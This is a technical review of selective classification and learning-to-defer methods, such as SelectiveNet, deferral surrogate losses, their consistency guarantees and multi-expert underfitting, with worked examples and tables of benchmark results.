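
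Later researchers have also delayed abstention. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes a delay that lets a model learn the original classes before optimizing for selective classification.

*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* sets the payoff separately for each example instead of using a fixed warm-up. The payoff is the square of the total bet divided by the sum of the squared bets on each class. It equals the number of classes if the network bets equally on all of them and 1 if it bets on only one. An untrained network therefore gets a payoff that gives it no reason to abstain, even partly, and the payoff falls as its bets become more concentrated. On handwritten digits with 80% of the training labels corrupted, this method reached 95.0% test accuracy, compared with 46.7% for a fixed payoff and 21.7% for ordinary cross-entropy. These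 figures measure resistance to bad labels, not how well the network chooses when to abstain.

### SelectiveNet and a coverage target

A designer can also leave out the abstention penalty and require a certain coverage instead. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) built a network whose shared layers feed three outputs, called heads. The prediction head classifies the image. The selection head gives the image a score, g, between 0 and 1, and the network answers if the score is high enough. The auxiliary head also classifies the image, but only during training.

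The main loss is the average of g times the cross-entropy, divided by the average of g, plus a penalty if the average of g falls below the target coverage, c:

penalty = 32 · (c − average g)²

Without the division, the network could bring the loss to zero by setting g to zero everywhere. With it, halving every score doesn't change the loss, but lowering the score of an example with an above-average loss still helps. The penalty is needed to stop the network from keeping only its few easiest examples, which the division alone would allow. With a target of 70%, a coverage of 69% adds only 0.003 to the loss, while total abstention would add 15.7, nearly seven times the cross-entropy of an untrained ten-class network.

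The auxiliary head addresses slow learning by applying an ordinary loss to every example, with the same weight as the main loss, so the shared layers keep learning from images the selection head rejects. An example with a score near zero contributes almost nothing to the main loss. Without another source of gradient, the network would concentrate on some part of the training set before it had learned accurate basic features, and Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that it would then tend to overfit to the wrong part. The auxiliary loss serves the same purpose as a warm-up but continues throughout training.

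The penalty applies only when coverage is too low, so coverage can still end up too high. With a target of 70% on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet answered 77% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this after training by choosing a new cut-off for g on a separate set of images, which don't need labels. The same correction can give any network the desired coverage, but it can't fix a network that collapsed so early that its scores no longer distinguish easy images from hard ones.

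A target for total coverage also doesn't control which cases the network declines to answer. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, looked at seven datasets with one rare class. At a coverage target of 70%, the rare class's share of the cases SelectiveNet answered was about 38% of its share of the data. Most of the other methods had the same problem to some degree, and 11 of 18 fell below half.

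### Comparison with plain confidence thresholds

The simplest alternative, called *softmax response*, is to train an ordinary classifier, take its highest output probability as its confidence, and abstain when that falls below a cut-off chosen after training. The network can't abstain during training, so the feedback between abstaining and not learning can't arise. A bad cut-off can still make the classifier always or never abstain, but changing the cut-off doesn't require retraining.

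The newer designs initially seemed worth the extra risk. The table shows the percentage of errors among answered CIFAR-10 images, as Ziyin and colleagues reported it, with the first two methods' figures taken from Geifman and El-Yaniv.

| Coverage | Confidence threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers (payoff 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
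| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Deep Gamblers had fewer errors even at full coverage (the top row), where the network rejects nothing, so some of its advantage came from a better classifier. In a test on handwritten digits, Ziyin and colleagues also found that thresholding a Deep Gamblers network's confidence rejected almost the same images as using its learned reserve.

*Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) likewise concluded that the leading methods of the time did well because training produced classifiers that generalized better, not because of their selection mechanisms. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that SelectiveNet does better across a range of coverages when softmax response replaces its own selection score. An abstention option may therefore be useful in training even if the finished system relies on confidence instead of the abstention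 output.

Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 18 methods on 44 datasets, and their results show no general advantage for learned abstention. On two-class tasks, at a target coverage of 70%, a plain confidence threshold made 36% as many errors as always naming the most common class, while Deep Gamblers made 56% as many. Averaging the confidence of several networks ranked first at every coverage. However, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best, so the results don't show that thresholds beat most of the alternatives.

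Thresholds are known to work poorly when the training labels are systematically wrong. In another experiment, Thulasidasan and colleagues randomized the labels of every monkey in the training set. An ordinary network then classified many monkeys in the test set with at least 90% confidence, so a threshold would have accepted those answers, though most were wrong. The deep abstaining classifier abstained on about 80% of the monkeys. Across the whole test set, it had a small but consistent advantage over thresholds. Pugnana and colleagues didn't include the deep abstaining classifier or test for corrupted labels, so their benchmark doesn't show whether that advantage extends to other data.

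## Which losses train a deferral rule, and what does their consistency guarantee?

A confidence threshold doesn't account for who receives the deferred case. To learn when a particular expert would do better, a system needs a training loss that includes the expert's answers. Researchers have proposed several such losses, most with a proof of consistency, meaning that minimizing the expected loss gives the optimal deferral rule. Even with such a proof, networks trained on these losses can still end up always or never deferring.

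### Separate functions for answering and deferring

The early losses let a system abstain but included no expert to defer to. In *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) studied yes-or-no questions with a fixed penalty for abstaining. The sign of a single score gives the answer, and the system abstains if the score is too close to zero. Their surrogate loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so it has no false minima) and resembles the hinge loss used in support vector machines. They proved that minimizing its expected value also minimizes the true expected cost.

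In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) trained a classifier and a separate rejector, so that abstaining no longer had to depend on the classifier's confidence. Their losses were consistent for two labels, but Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* that these losses can't be consistent when extended to more than two. They also found that simpler methods could do better in practice, and returned to using confidence scores to decide when to abstain.

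*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows by example that a training loss built from two reasonable parts can have its minimum in the wrong place. The system in the example chooses between two experts and decides whether to acquire extra information for the chosen one. Choosing expert 1 gives a loss of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while choosing expert 2 gives a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is therefore expert 1 without the information.

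If the training loss multiplies an exponential loss for one decision by an exponential loss for the other, its lowest possible value for each expert is twice the square root of the product of that expert's two costs. This value is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, so training switches to favoring expert 2 because of the cost of information that no sensible policy would acquire.

### Deferral as one more class

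Mozannar and Sontag avoided the problem by using a single function. For K classes, their network has K + 1 outputs, which are probabilities that add up to 1, and it defers when the deferral output is the largest. With no fee, the loss on one training example is

loss = −log p(right label) − [expert right] · log p(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the expert answered this example correctly and 0 if not.

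To find the minimum, take one input x. Let η₁, …, η_K be the true probabilities of the classes and A the chance that the expert is right. The expected loss on this input is

−η₁ log p₁ − … − η_K log p_K − A log p(defer)

This is an ordinary cross-entropy, except that the weights add up to 1 + A instead of 1. Dividing everything by 1 + A turns the weights into probabilities without moving the minimum, and a cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs equal the weights. The best outputs are therefore

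p_i = η_i / (1 + A) and p(defer) = A / (1 + A).

Because every output has the same divisor, the deferral output is the largest exactly when A exceeds the probability of the most likely class. This is the optimal rule when there is no fee.

Suppose the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the expert is right 80% of the time. The divisor is 1.8, so the best outputs are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 for the classes and 0.44 for deferring. The network defers. This is correct because the expert would be wrong 20% of the time and the classifier 40%. If the expert were right 50% of the time, the outputs would be 0.40, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.33, and the network would answer itself.

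Madras and colleagues' scheme fails this test when extended to several classes. It compares the classifier's cross-entropy with the expert's error rate, which is on a different scale. With the same class probabilities, the classifier's cross-entropy can't go below 0.90. An expert who is wrong half the time adds only 0.50, so deferring minimizes the loss, even though the classifier would be wrong only 40% of the time.

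In training, the same mismatch can have the opposite effect. Mozannar and Sontag tried this scheme on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was always right on some of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The classifier's training loss fell toward zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, so the network learned never to defer.

Their own loss rewards deferral wherever the expert is right, no matter how well the classifier fits the training images. Training with this loss gave accuracy about one percentage point higher on average than a method that trains separate models of the classifier's and the expert's confidence and compares them. The advantage was larger with little data. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the other method.

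*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends the loss to several experts and to deferral penalties that include a fee. It gives each expert a separate output and weights that expert's term in the loss by one minus the penalty for deferring to them. The loss's minimum still gives the correct deferral rule, although fees and additional experts can make the loss harder to train on.

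### Estimating the expert's accuracy

The network's outputs also contain an estimate of the expert's accuracy, A. When the loss is at its minimum, dividing the deferral output by one minus itself gives A, as in 0.44/0.56 ≈ 0.8. Since A can't exceed 1, the deferral output should never be above one half. But the *softmax*, the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities, allows any value up to 1.

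Suppose the expert is always right and the two labels are equally likely. The best outputs are 0.25 for each label and 0.50 for deferring. A network that outputs 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 also defers, but the formula then gives an expert accuracy of 49, or 4,900%.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those estimates at 1, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was still 7.6 percentage points.

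Such errors don't matter if the system only has to pick the larger of two outputs and still picks correctly, but they do if someone uses the estimates to apply a fee after training. An estimate of 1 for an expert who is right 75% of the time overstates the gain from deferring by 0.25, so the system would defer cases even when the fee exceeds the value of the expert's help by up to 0.25.

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative is a *one-versus-all* loss. The network answers K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions, one for each class about whether it is the label and one about whether the expert is right. Each answer has its own logistic loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. In the example with three classes, the best outputs are simply 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, and the system defers because 0.8 is the largest.

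This loss is also consistent, and it reduced the average gap on CIFAR-10 to 3.0 points without lowering accuracy. However, its estimated class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all methods may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced the impossible estimates instead to treating the deferral output exactly like a class output. They proved that the estimates are unbounded for a family of losses that do this, including losses with no softmax. Unlike class probabilities, an expert's accuracy doesn't have to sum to 1 with any other quantity.

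Their *asymmetric softmax* therefore computes the class probabilities from the class scores alone. The expert's accuracy has its own formula,

estimated accuracy = E / (E + S − M)

where E is the exponential of the deferral score, S is the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, and M is the largest of those exponentials. The result is always between 0 and 1.

The formula also preserves the decision rule. The top class has probability M/S = M / (M + S − M), so this probability and the estimated accuracy both have the form z / (z + S − M), which increases with z. The estimated accuracy is therefore above the top class's probability exactly when E is larger than M. In the example, if the class exponentials are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an estimated accuracy of 0.8 requires an E of 1.6, since 1.6/(1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8. E is then larger than M, which is 0.6, so the system defers.

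Cao and colleagues compared these losses on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest.

| Loss | Error | Coverage | Average gap in estimated expert accuracy | Error if at most 10% of cases may be deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class with ordinary softmax | 18.7% | 40% | 11.1 points | 59.4% |
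| One-versus-all | 19.6% | 70% | 7.3 points | 31.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 19.3% | 85% | 6.0 points | 22.9% |

The total error is nearly the same in every row, but the ordinary softmax sent the expert about four times as many cases as the asymmetric one. Cao and colleagues see the higher coverage as an advantage of their loss. With no deferral fee, policies with the same error are equally good under the loss, so higher coverage is better only if the expert's time has a cost that the loss leaves out, as it usually does. The last column shows that the network relying on the expert for most cases could not classify many of them itself, which matters if the expert becomes less available.

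### Bayes consistency and limited networks

All three losses in the table are *Bayes-consistent*, which is the full name for what has been called consistency so far. In plain words, a policy that gets close to the lowest possible surrogate loss also gets close to the lowest possible true cost. To state it exactly, let C(h) be the expected true cost of a policy h and S(h) its expected surrogate loss, and let C\* and S\* be their lowest values over all functions. The surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for every distribution of data and every sequence of policies h₁, h₂, …,

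S(hₙ) → S\* implies C(hₙ) → C\*.

Bayes consistency gives no guarantee for the smaller set of functions, H, that a real network can represent. *Realizable H-consistency* does, but only for distributions on which some policy in H makes no errors, meaning C(h) = 0. On every such distribution, every policy in H that minimizes the surrogate S over H must also have C(h) = 0.

Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property. Suppose a perfect policy defers some cases to an expert who is always right about them. On those cases, the loss includes both −log p(right label) and −log p(defer), so its minimum is 1.39, where each probability is one half. As the probability of deferring approaches one, the probability of the right label approaches zero and the loss grows without limit. A network with limited capacity therefore uses some of that capacity to label cases it should defer.

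Mozannar and Sontag saw this effect in 200 simulated tasks with linear models. Their consistent loss did no better than comparing separate confidence scores. A variant that ignored the label wherever the expert was right was 6.4 points more accurate than comparing confidence scores, although it isn't Bayes-consistent.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that puts the two terms inside one logarithm:

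loss = −2 log( p(right label) + [expert right] · p(defer) )

When the expert is right, the network can bring this loss to zero by predicting the label, by deferring, or by any mixture of the two, but when the expert is wrong, it can do so only by predicting the label.

The proof of realizable H-consistency starts from the fact that the loss is at least 0.81 whenever the system makes an error, so a policy with an average loss near zero makes almost no errors. If H contains a perfect policy, multiplying all its scores by ever larger numbers brings the average loss toward zero, so every minimizer must be free of errors. The proof works only if H contains these scaled-up versions, as linear models and many neural networks do.

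The new loss came close to zero error on the artificial problem where the earlier methods had failed. Mozannar and colleagues then added noise, so that even the best policy was wrong on 7.5% of cases and the theorem no longer applied. With 1,000 examples, the new loss had an error of 17.8%, which was better than the best older method (21.4%) but much worse than a slow, exact search (11.2%).

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, again with Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, provided the price of deferral is just the expert's error. They also introduced a family of losses that includes it. One member has both properties at any price between 0 and 1:

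loss = 1 − p(right label) − (1 − price) · p(defer)

This is the average true loss of a system that samples its decision according to its outputs. It is linear in the outputs, so it appears in the next table as the linear loss.

| Loss | Bayes-consistent | Realizable H-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Madras scheme for several classes | No | Yes |
| Extra class with ordinary softmax | Yes | No |
| One-versus-all | Yes | No |
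| Both terms in one logarithm | Yes, if the price is the expert's error | Yes |
| Linear loss | Yes, at any price from 0 to 1 | Yes |

The Madras scheme is realizable H-consistent and still learned never to defer on CIFAR-10, so this property alone doesn't prevent collapse. When the loss includes a fee for every deferral, a policy with zero loss can never defer. The guarantee then covers only problems that the classifier can solve perfectly by itself, where never deferring is the right answer.

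Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on real datasets of hate speech, photographs and predictions of reoffending. On each dataset, the accuracies of the combined systems were within one percentage point of each other, and losses with both properties weren't clearly better than the rest. Coverage varied more, from 45% to 59% on hate speech and from 48% to 70% on reoffending.

### How close is close enough?

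Both properties describe what happens at the minimum or in the limit, but training always stops somewhere short of it. An *H-consistency bound* gives a limit on the excess true cost when the surrogate loss is still a certain distance from its minimum. Let C\*_H and S\*_H be the lowest values within H. The bound has the form

C(h) − C\*_H + M_C ≤ Γ( S(h) − S\*_H + M_S )

for every policy h in H and every distribution, where Γ is a concave function that never decreases and is zero at zero.

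M_C and M_S are *minimizability gaps*. Each is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single policy in H can achieve and the average loss if a different policy in H could be chosen for every input. For example, a straight boundary may classify any one scan correctly but not all of them at once. The gap is zero if H contains all functions, so an H-consistency bound implies Bayes consistency.

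With the gaps at zero, the bound for the single-logarithm loss is Γ(t) = √(2t). Training must therefore bring the surrogate within 0.00005 of its minimum to guarantee a cost within 0.01 of the best, or one extra error per hundred cases. For the linear loss, Γ(t) = (K + 1) · t, so with ten classes the same guarantee requires coming within 0.0009. Montreuil and colleagues prove a similar square-root bound for choosing among fixed experts who charge fees, where the excess cost can grow with the largest possible price. These bounds describe the worst case, and a trained system may do much better.

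If the surrogate's minimizability gap isn't zero, the right side of the bound stays above zero even for the policy in H with the lowest surrogate loss, so the bound doesn't guarantee that this policy is good. This is why Mozannar and Sontag's loss can have an H-consistency bound without being realizable H-consistent.

Tighter bounds are possible when close decisions are rare. Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that the expected loss can approach its minimum faster if the probability of a label is seldom near the values at which the best decision changes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended this idea to several experts, showing that a square-root bound improves toward a linear one if the best option nearly always beats the next best by a clear margin. Gains bunched around the fee violate this condition, so the theory is weakest where a small error in the estimated gain can switch the policy from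 one extreme to the other.

The 2025 paper also extends the linear loss to several experts with all three guarantees, if the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together. If the classifier is trained beforehand and counts as one of three or more experts, the proofs require a much stronger assumption. When the penalty for deferring is the expert's error, they assume that at most one expert is right on any case. Competent radiologists agree about most scans, so few real panels would meet this assumption.

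In one of the paper's experiments, the system could classify photographs of house numbers itself or defer to either of two simulated experts, each of whom knew 30% of the classes. Training with three different losses gave accuracies of 95.8%, 95.9% and 96.1%, but the system kept 79%, 65% and 27% of the cases, respectively. If the classifier and an expert are both right and there is no fee, deferring and answering are equally good, so a consistent loss leaves the deferral rate largely undetermined.

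### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems describes how training proceeds. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is convex in the network's scores, but not in the parameters that produce them. The single-logarithm loss isn't convex even in the scores. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a convex loss with the same guarantee would contradict their proof that the linear problem is computationally hard. In their simulations, gradient descent still reached zero training error, but they haven't proved that it must.

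The linear loss has the most complete set of guarantees about its minimum, but it gives a network that has collapsed to never deferring only a very small gradient toward that minimum. In the earlier example, the top class has a probability of 0.6 and the expert is right 80% of the time. If the network has nearly stopped deferring and outputs 0.001 for deferral and 0.999 for the top class, the linear loss's gradient that raises the deferral score is 0.001 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.0002. Under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, it is about 0.8, roughly 4,000 times as large.

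The theorems also take the deferral fee as given. In the earlier example with easy, medium and hard cases, the true fee is 0.20 and the best policy costs 0.16. If the designer enters a fee of 0.40 by mistake, a consistent loss leads to never deferring, which costs 0.19. If the designer enters a subsidy of 0.10, it leads to always deferring, which costs 0.30 at the true fee. In both cases, more data and better training bring the system closer to the wrong constant policy.

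The training data can also make the penalty for deferring wrong. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the right label and the expert's answer must be separate. For chest X-rays, the label might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert's answer the reading of one who wasn't among them. Suppose a hospital has only one reading per scan and uses it as both. The expert then appears to be right every time, so A is 1 on every scan. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is then lowest when the deferral output is one half everywhere. A class's output can reach one half only if its label is certain, so the system learns to defer every scan whose label is in any doubt, however often the radiologist is wrong.

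## Why do consistent losses still defer too much or too little in practice?

A consistent loss has its minimum in the right place, but a network has to find that minimum from a limited number of examples. Some consistent losses make the right label hard to tell from the wrong ones when each deferral is penalized or when there are several experts to choose from. The classifier then makes more mistakes, and so does the deferral rule. Routers that choose between language models also defer too much or too little, though often for simpler reasons.

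### How a fee blurs the labels

Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives each option a weight equal to a constant minus that option's cost. The constant must be at least the highest possible cost, because a negative weight would let the loss fall without limit. Without a fee for deferring, the highest cost is 1, for a wrong answer from the model or the expert. With a fee of c, the highest cost is 1 + c, for deferring to an expert who is wrong.

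Narasimhan and colleagues worked out what happens when the constant rises to 1 + c. For K labels, the loss on one training example becomes

loss = −log p(right label) − c · (log p₁ + … + log p_K) − [expert right] · log p(defer)

The new middle term rewards the network for giving probability to every label, including the wrong ones. It does so because, when the expert is wrong, deferring incurs a larger loss than even a wrong answer, by the amount of the fee. Engineers call this kind of term *label smoothing* and sometimes add a little of it to keep a network from becoming overconfident. Here the total amount grows with the number of labels.

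Suppose the expert is always wrong about some input, and let η_i be the true probability of label i. The network should then never defer, and the best outputs are

p_i = (η_i + c) / (1 + K · c).

With 100 labels and a fee of 0.2, the divisor is 21. If the right label has a probability of 0.9 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.1 equally, the right label's output is 1.1/21, or 0.052, and each other label's is about 0.010. The margin between them shrinks from 0.90 to 0.04. With ten labels, it would shrink only to 0.30.

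The right label still ranks first, so the loss is still consistent. But an estimation error that wouldn't change the top choice when the margin is 0.90 can easily change it when the margin is 0.04. On a training example where the expert is wrong, 94% of the total weight goes to wrong labels.

Narasimhan and colleagues saw this effect in a small network that could defer to a larger one on CIFAR-100. As they raised the penalty for deferring, the small network's accuracy fell even on its own training images, and its predicted probabilities spread more evenly across the classes. This failure to fit the training data is called *underfitting*. They found the same problem when they extended the one-versus-all loss to include this penalty.

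Mozannar and Sontag's original version is slightly better because its constant rises above 1 only on examples where the expert is wrong, so the smoothing disappears wherever the expert is right. In the example with 100 labels, the margin is 0.30 when the expert is right 94% of the time and 0.04 when the expert guesses. But the classifier most needs to be right on the inputs where the expert guesses, because the expert can't do so reliably.

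At high fees, the jointly trained systems did clearly worse than the same small network trained the ordinary way, without deferral. The damage to the classifier from joint training outweighed the benefit of having an expert. Someone who saw only that comparison might wrongly conclude that never deferring was the best policy.

### Applying the fee after training

Both of Narasimhan and colleagues' repairs keep the fee away from the classifier. In *threshold correction*, the network trains with no fee and learns to estimate the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error. The system then defers when

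1 − (top label's probability) > (expert's estimated error) + fee.

One trained network works for every fee, because the fee affects only this comparison. But the method depends on good estimates. Its expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most (1 + c) times the average total error in the label probabilities, plus twice the average error in the expert's estimated error rate. Since an ordinary softmax can badly overestimate the expert's accuracy, Narasimhan and colleagues used a hybrid loss, with a softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for whether the expert is right.

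The other repair, *rejector training*, freezes a classifier that has already trained without a fee and fits only a deferral score, r. The system defers when r is positive, and the loss is

[classifier wrong] · log(1 + e^(−r)) + (fee + [expert wrong]) · log(1 + e^r).

If s is the classifier's chance of error and e is the expert's, the best r corresponds to a probability of s / (s + e + fee), and the system defers when this exceeds one half. On the hard cases in the earlier three-group example, the classifier is wrong 45% of the time and the expert 10%. With a fee of 0.20, the probability is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60, so the system defers. With a fee of 0.40, it is 0.47, so the system does not defer. Both decisions are right, and the fee does not affect the label outputs.

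In a simulation with a linear classifier, rejector training did better than threshold correction, because a linear model could not estimate the label probabilities well enough for threshold correction to work well. Threshold correction did slightly better on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both methods helped most when the fee for deferring was high and the system deferred few cases. Neither can make up for a poor classifier, because the classifier's errors carry over into the final policy.

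### Removing the smoothing from the loss

In *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for a loss that could handle a fee in a single round of training. They noted that the deferral decision compares the expert with only the top label, so the other labels don't need the extra weight c. If the loss gives that weight to the top label alone, the correct label's output in the 100-label example is 0.917 and each other label's is below 0.001, so the margin is 0.92 instead of 0.04.

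Nobody knows in advance which label is most likely, so Liu and colleagues give the extra weight to whichever label the network currently ranks first. They proved that the resulting loss is still consistent, because it reaches its lowest possible value only when the extra weight goes to a label that really is the most likely. The proof doesn't show that training will always correct a network that starts by ranking the wrong label first.

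They tested the method on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 50 classes and guessed on the others. The table gives the cost per 100 images, including fees, measured in errors, with coverage in brackets.

| Fee | Usual cross-entropy | Same, without smoothing | Usual one-versus-all | Same, without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2 (80%) | 20.6 (81%) | 24.7 (76%) | 22.9 (89%) |
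| 0.2 | 25.4 (83%) | 22.4 (84%) | 31.5 (77%) | 23.6 (92%) |
| 0.3 | 31.7 (85%) | 23.8 (86%) | 42.7 (66%) | 24.0 (93%) |
| 0.4 | 35.3 (87%) | 24.4 (88%) | 50.7 (75%) | 25.2 (92%) |

The higher fee accounts for some of the increase. Excluding fees, mistakes rose from about 20 to 30 per 100 images with the usual cross-entropy loss, but only from about 19 to 20 without the smoothing.

None of these systems collapsed. With cross-entropy, the systems trained with the usual loss and the corrected one deferred almost the same share of images at every fee, and both deferred less as the fee rose. The usual loss led to a much higher cost because its classifier had become worse at the images it kept, which the deferral rate alone would not show.

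In the one-versus-all columns, the system trained with the usual loss deferred 34% of the images when the fee was 0.3, up from 24% when it was 0.1. An optimal policy never defers more when the fee rises. The higher fee had damaged the classifier so much that the system relied more on the expert. Underfitting can therefore distort deferral badly, and in the wrong direction, without making a system always or never defer.

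### How extra experts drown the classifier

With a single expert and no fee, the smoothing term disappears. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao et al., 2026) showed that underfitting still occurs with several experts, even without a fee. Researchers had thought, based on the single-expert case, that it affected only systems with fees.

The usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds one term, −log p(defer to j), for every expert j who is right on the example. If A_j is the chance that expert j is right, the best output for label i is

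p_i = η_i / (1 + A₁ + … + A_J).

With one expert who is right 75% of the time, a label with a probability of 0.9 gets an output of 0.51. With twenty such experts, the divisor rises from 1.75 to 16 and the output falls to 0.056. The margins between labels shrink in the same proportion, much as they did with a fee. Listing the same expert twice also shrinks the margins, even though the duplicate adds no information and gives the policy no better option.

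*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* calculates that if n experts are correct on an example, the gradient lowers the correct label's score whenever that label's output is above 1/(n + 1). With 19 correct experts, that threshold is 5%. The gradient also grows with the number of correct experts, so easy examples on which all the experts agree dominate training.

Adding experts can increase a system's error rate, even though in principle the system could ignore the ones it doesn't need. Liu and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with simulated experts who each specialized in a few breeds of dog. When they went from 4 experts to 20, the error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with cross-entropy and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-versus-all loss. With cross-entropy, coverage stayed at about 89%, so the increase again came mostly from the classifier getting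 worse.

The deferral rate also shifted when the experts' answers came from real people. On the MiceBone dataset with cross-entropy loss, going from two human experts to eight raised the deferral rate from 39% to 56%, and the error rate rose from 15.2% to 16.7%.

### Rewarding one expert starves the rest

Liu and colleagues solved this by rewarding only one expert per example. Rewarding the network's highest-ranked expert only if that expert is right would make the loss jump whenever the ranking changes, which is bad for gradient descent. Their method, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), therefore rewards the highest-ranked expert among those who are right on the example. The divisor becomes 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so it can't exceed 2 however many experts there are.

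With PiCCE, the ImageNet error rate with cross-entropy fell slightly, from 42.1% to 41.3%, as the number of experts grew from 4 to 20. On MiceBone it fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. Deferral still rose there, from 31% to 39%, but this time the increase was worthwhile. A high deferral rate therefore doesn't prove that a policy has failed. On Chaoyang, another dataset with human experts, the one-versus-all version of PiCCE deferred 80% of cases to eight experts and was wrong on 1.0%, while the usual one-versus-all loss deferred 87% and was wrong on 2.5%.

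When an expert is right but isn't picked, the loss treats it like a wrong answer, and the gradient lowers that expert's score. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* uses a simulated task designed around this weakness, with two labels and two experts, a generalist and a specialist. On 85% of inputs, the classifier can be right 90% of the time and neither expert is useful. On the other 15%, the classifier can be right 60% of the time, the generalist is right 60% of the time, and the specialist is right 75% of the time. The best policy sends that 15% to the specialist.

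On the rare inputs, both experts are right 55% of the time, the specialist alone 20%, and the generalist alone 5%. If the network ranks the specialist higher, PiCCE credits the specialist with 75% of those inputs and the generalist with 5%. If it ranks the generalist higher, the generalist gets 60% and the specialist 20%. Each ranking produces credits that reinforce it, so gradient descent can settle on either one. The loss is lower when the specialist ranks higher, which is why PiCCE counts as consistent here, but a network that starts by ranking the generalist higher can still get stuck there.

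The table compares the results of six losses, averaged over five runs, with the best possible policy and the two constant ones.

| Policy or training loss | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 85% | 87.8% |
| Never defer | 100% | 85.5% |
| Always defer, to the better expert | 0% | 49.5% |
| Additive cross-entropy (rewards every correct expert) | 12.8% | 55.4% |
| Linear loss | 100% | 85.2% |
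| PiCCE | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| One-versus-all | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Decoupled loss | 84.9% | 87.5% |

Judged by coverage alone, PiCCE appears to defer reasonably, but it never deferred to the specialist. It sent cases to the generalist, who was no better than the classifier, and ended up less accurate than a system that never defers.

Additive cross-entropy and the linear loss both collapsed, one to never deferring and the other to deferring nearly everything. Never deferring was about two points less accurate than the three best losses, while deferring nearly everything was more than thirty points less accurate.

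The paper suggests that additive cross-entropy failed because it gives up to three times the usual weight to examples on which both experts are right. The linear loss probably failed because its gradient is weak, so a network that has nearly stopped deferring gets almost no push to start again.

### Separate outputs for labels and experts

These problems have a common source. The labels and the experts share one set of probabilities, so any credit for an expert comes at the expense of the labels. The *decoupled loss* in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* gives them separate outputs. A softmax over the labels alone produces the label probabilities, and each expert has an independent estimate, u_j, of the chance that this expert is right. The loss is

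−log p(right label) − (λ/J) · Σ_j ( [expert j right] · log u_j + [expert j wrong] · log(1 − u_j) )

where λ sets how much the experts count in total. The system defers to the expert with the highest u_j if that estimate is above the top label's probability.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, so the label scores receive the same gradients as in a classifier without experts. The gradient for each expert's score depends only on that expert. If two experts are right, both experts' estimates rise, and adding more experts doesn't push down the label scores. With one expert and no fee, the loss is the same kind of hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction. A fee can be built into the experts' training targets, so it doesn't smooth the labels. In a test that charged for consultations, coverage rose steadily from 77% to 94% as the fees increased, while the classifier's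 own accuracy stayed at about 92%.

A harder test used CIFAR-10 and up to 32 simulated experts. The best expert was right on 70% of the images, each additional expert was right slightly less often, and a weaker expert was never right when a stronger one was wrong. A good system would therefore have ignored all but the best expert.

| Training loss | Accuracy, 8 experts | Accuracy, 32 experts | Coverage, 32 experts |
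|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, never defers | 91.0% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Decoupled loss | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 80% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 64% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 48% |
| Additive cross-entropy | 81.5% | 71.2% | 31% |
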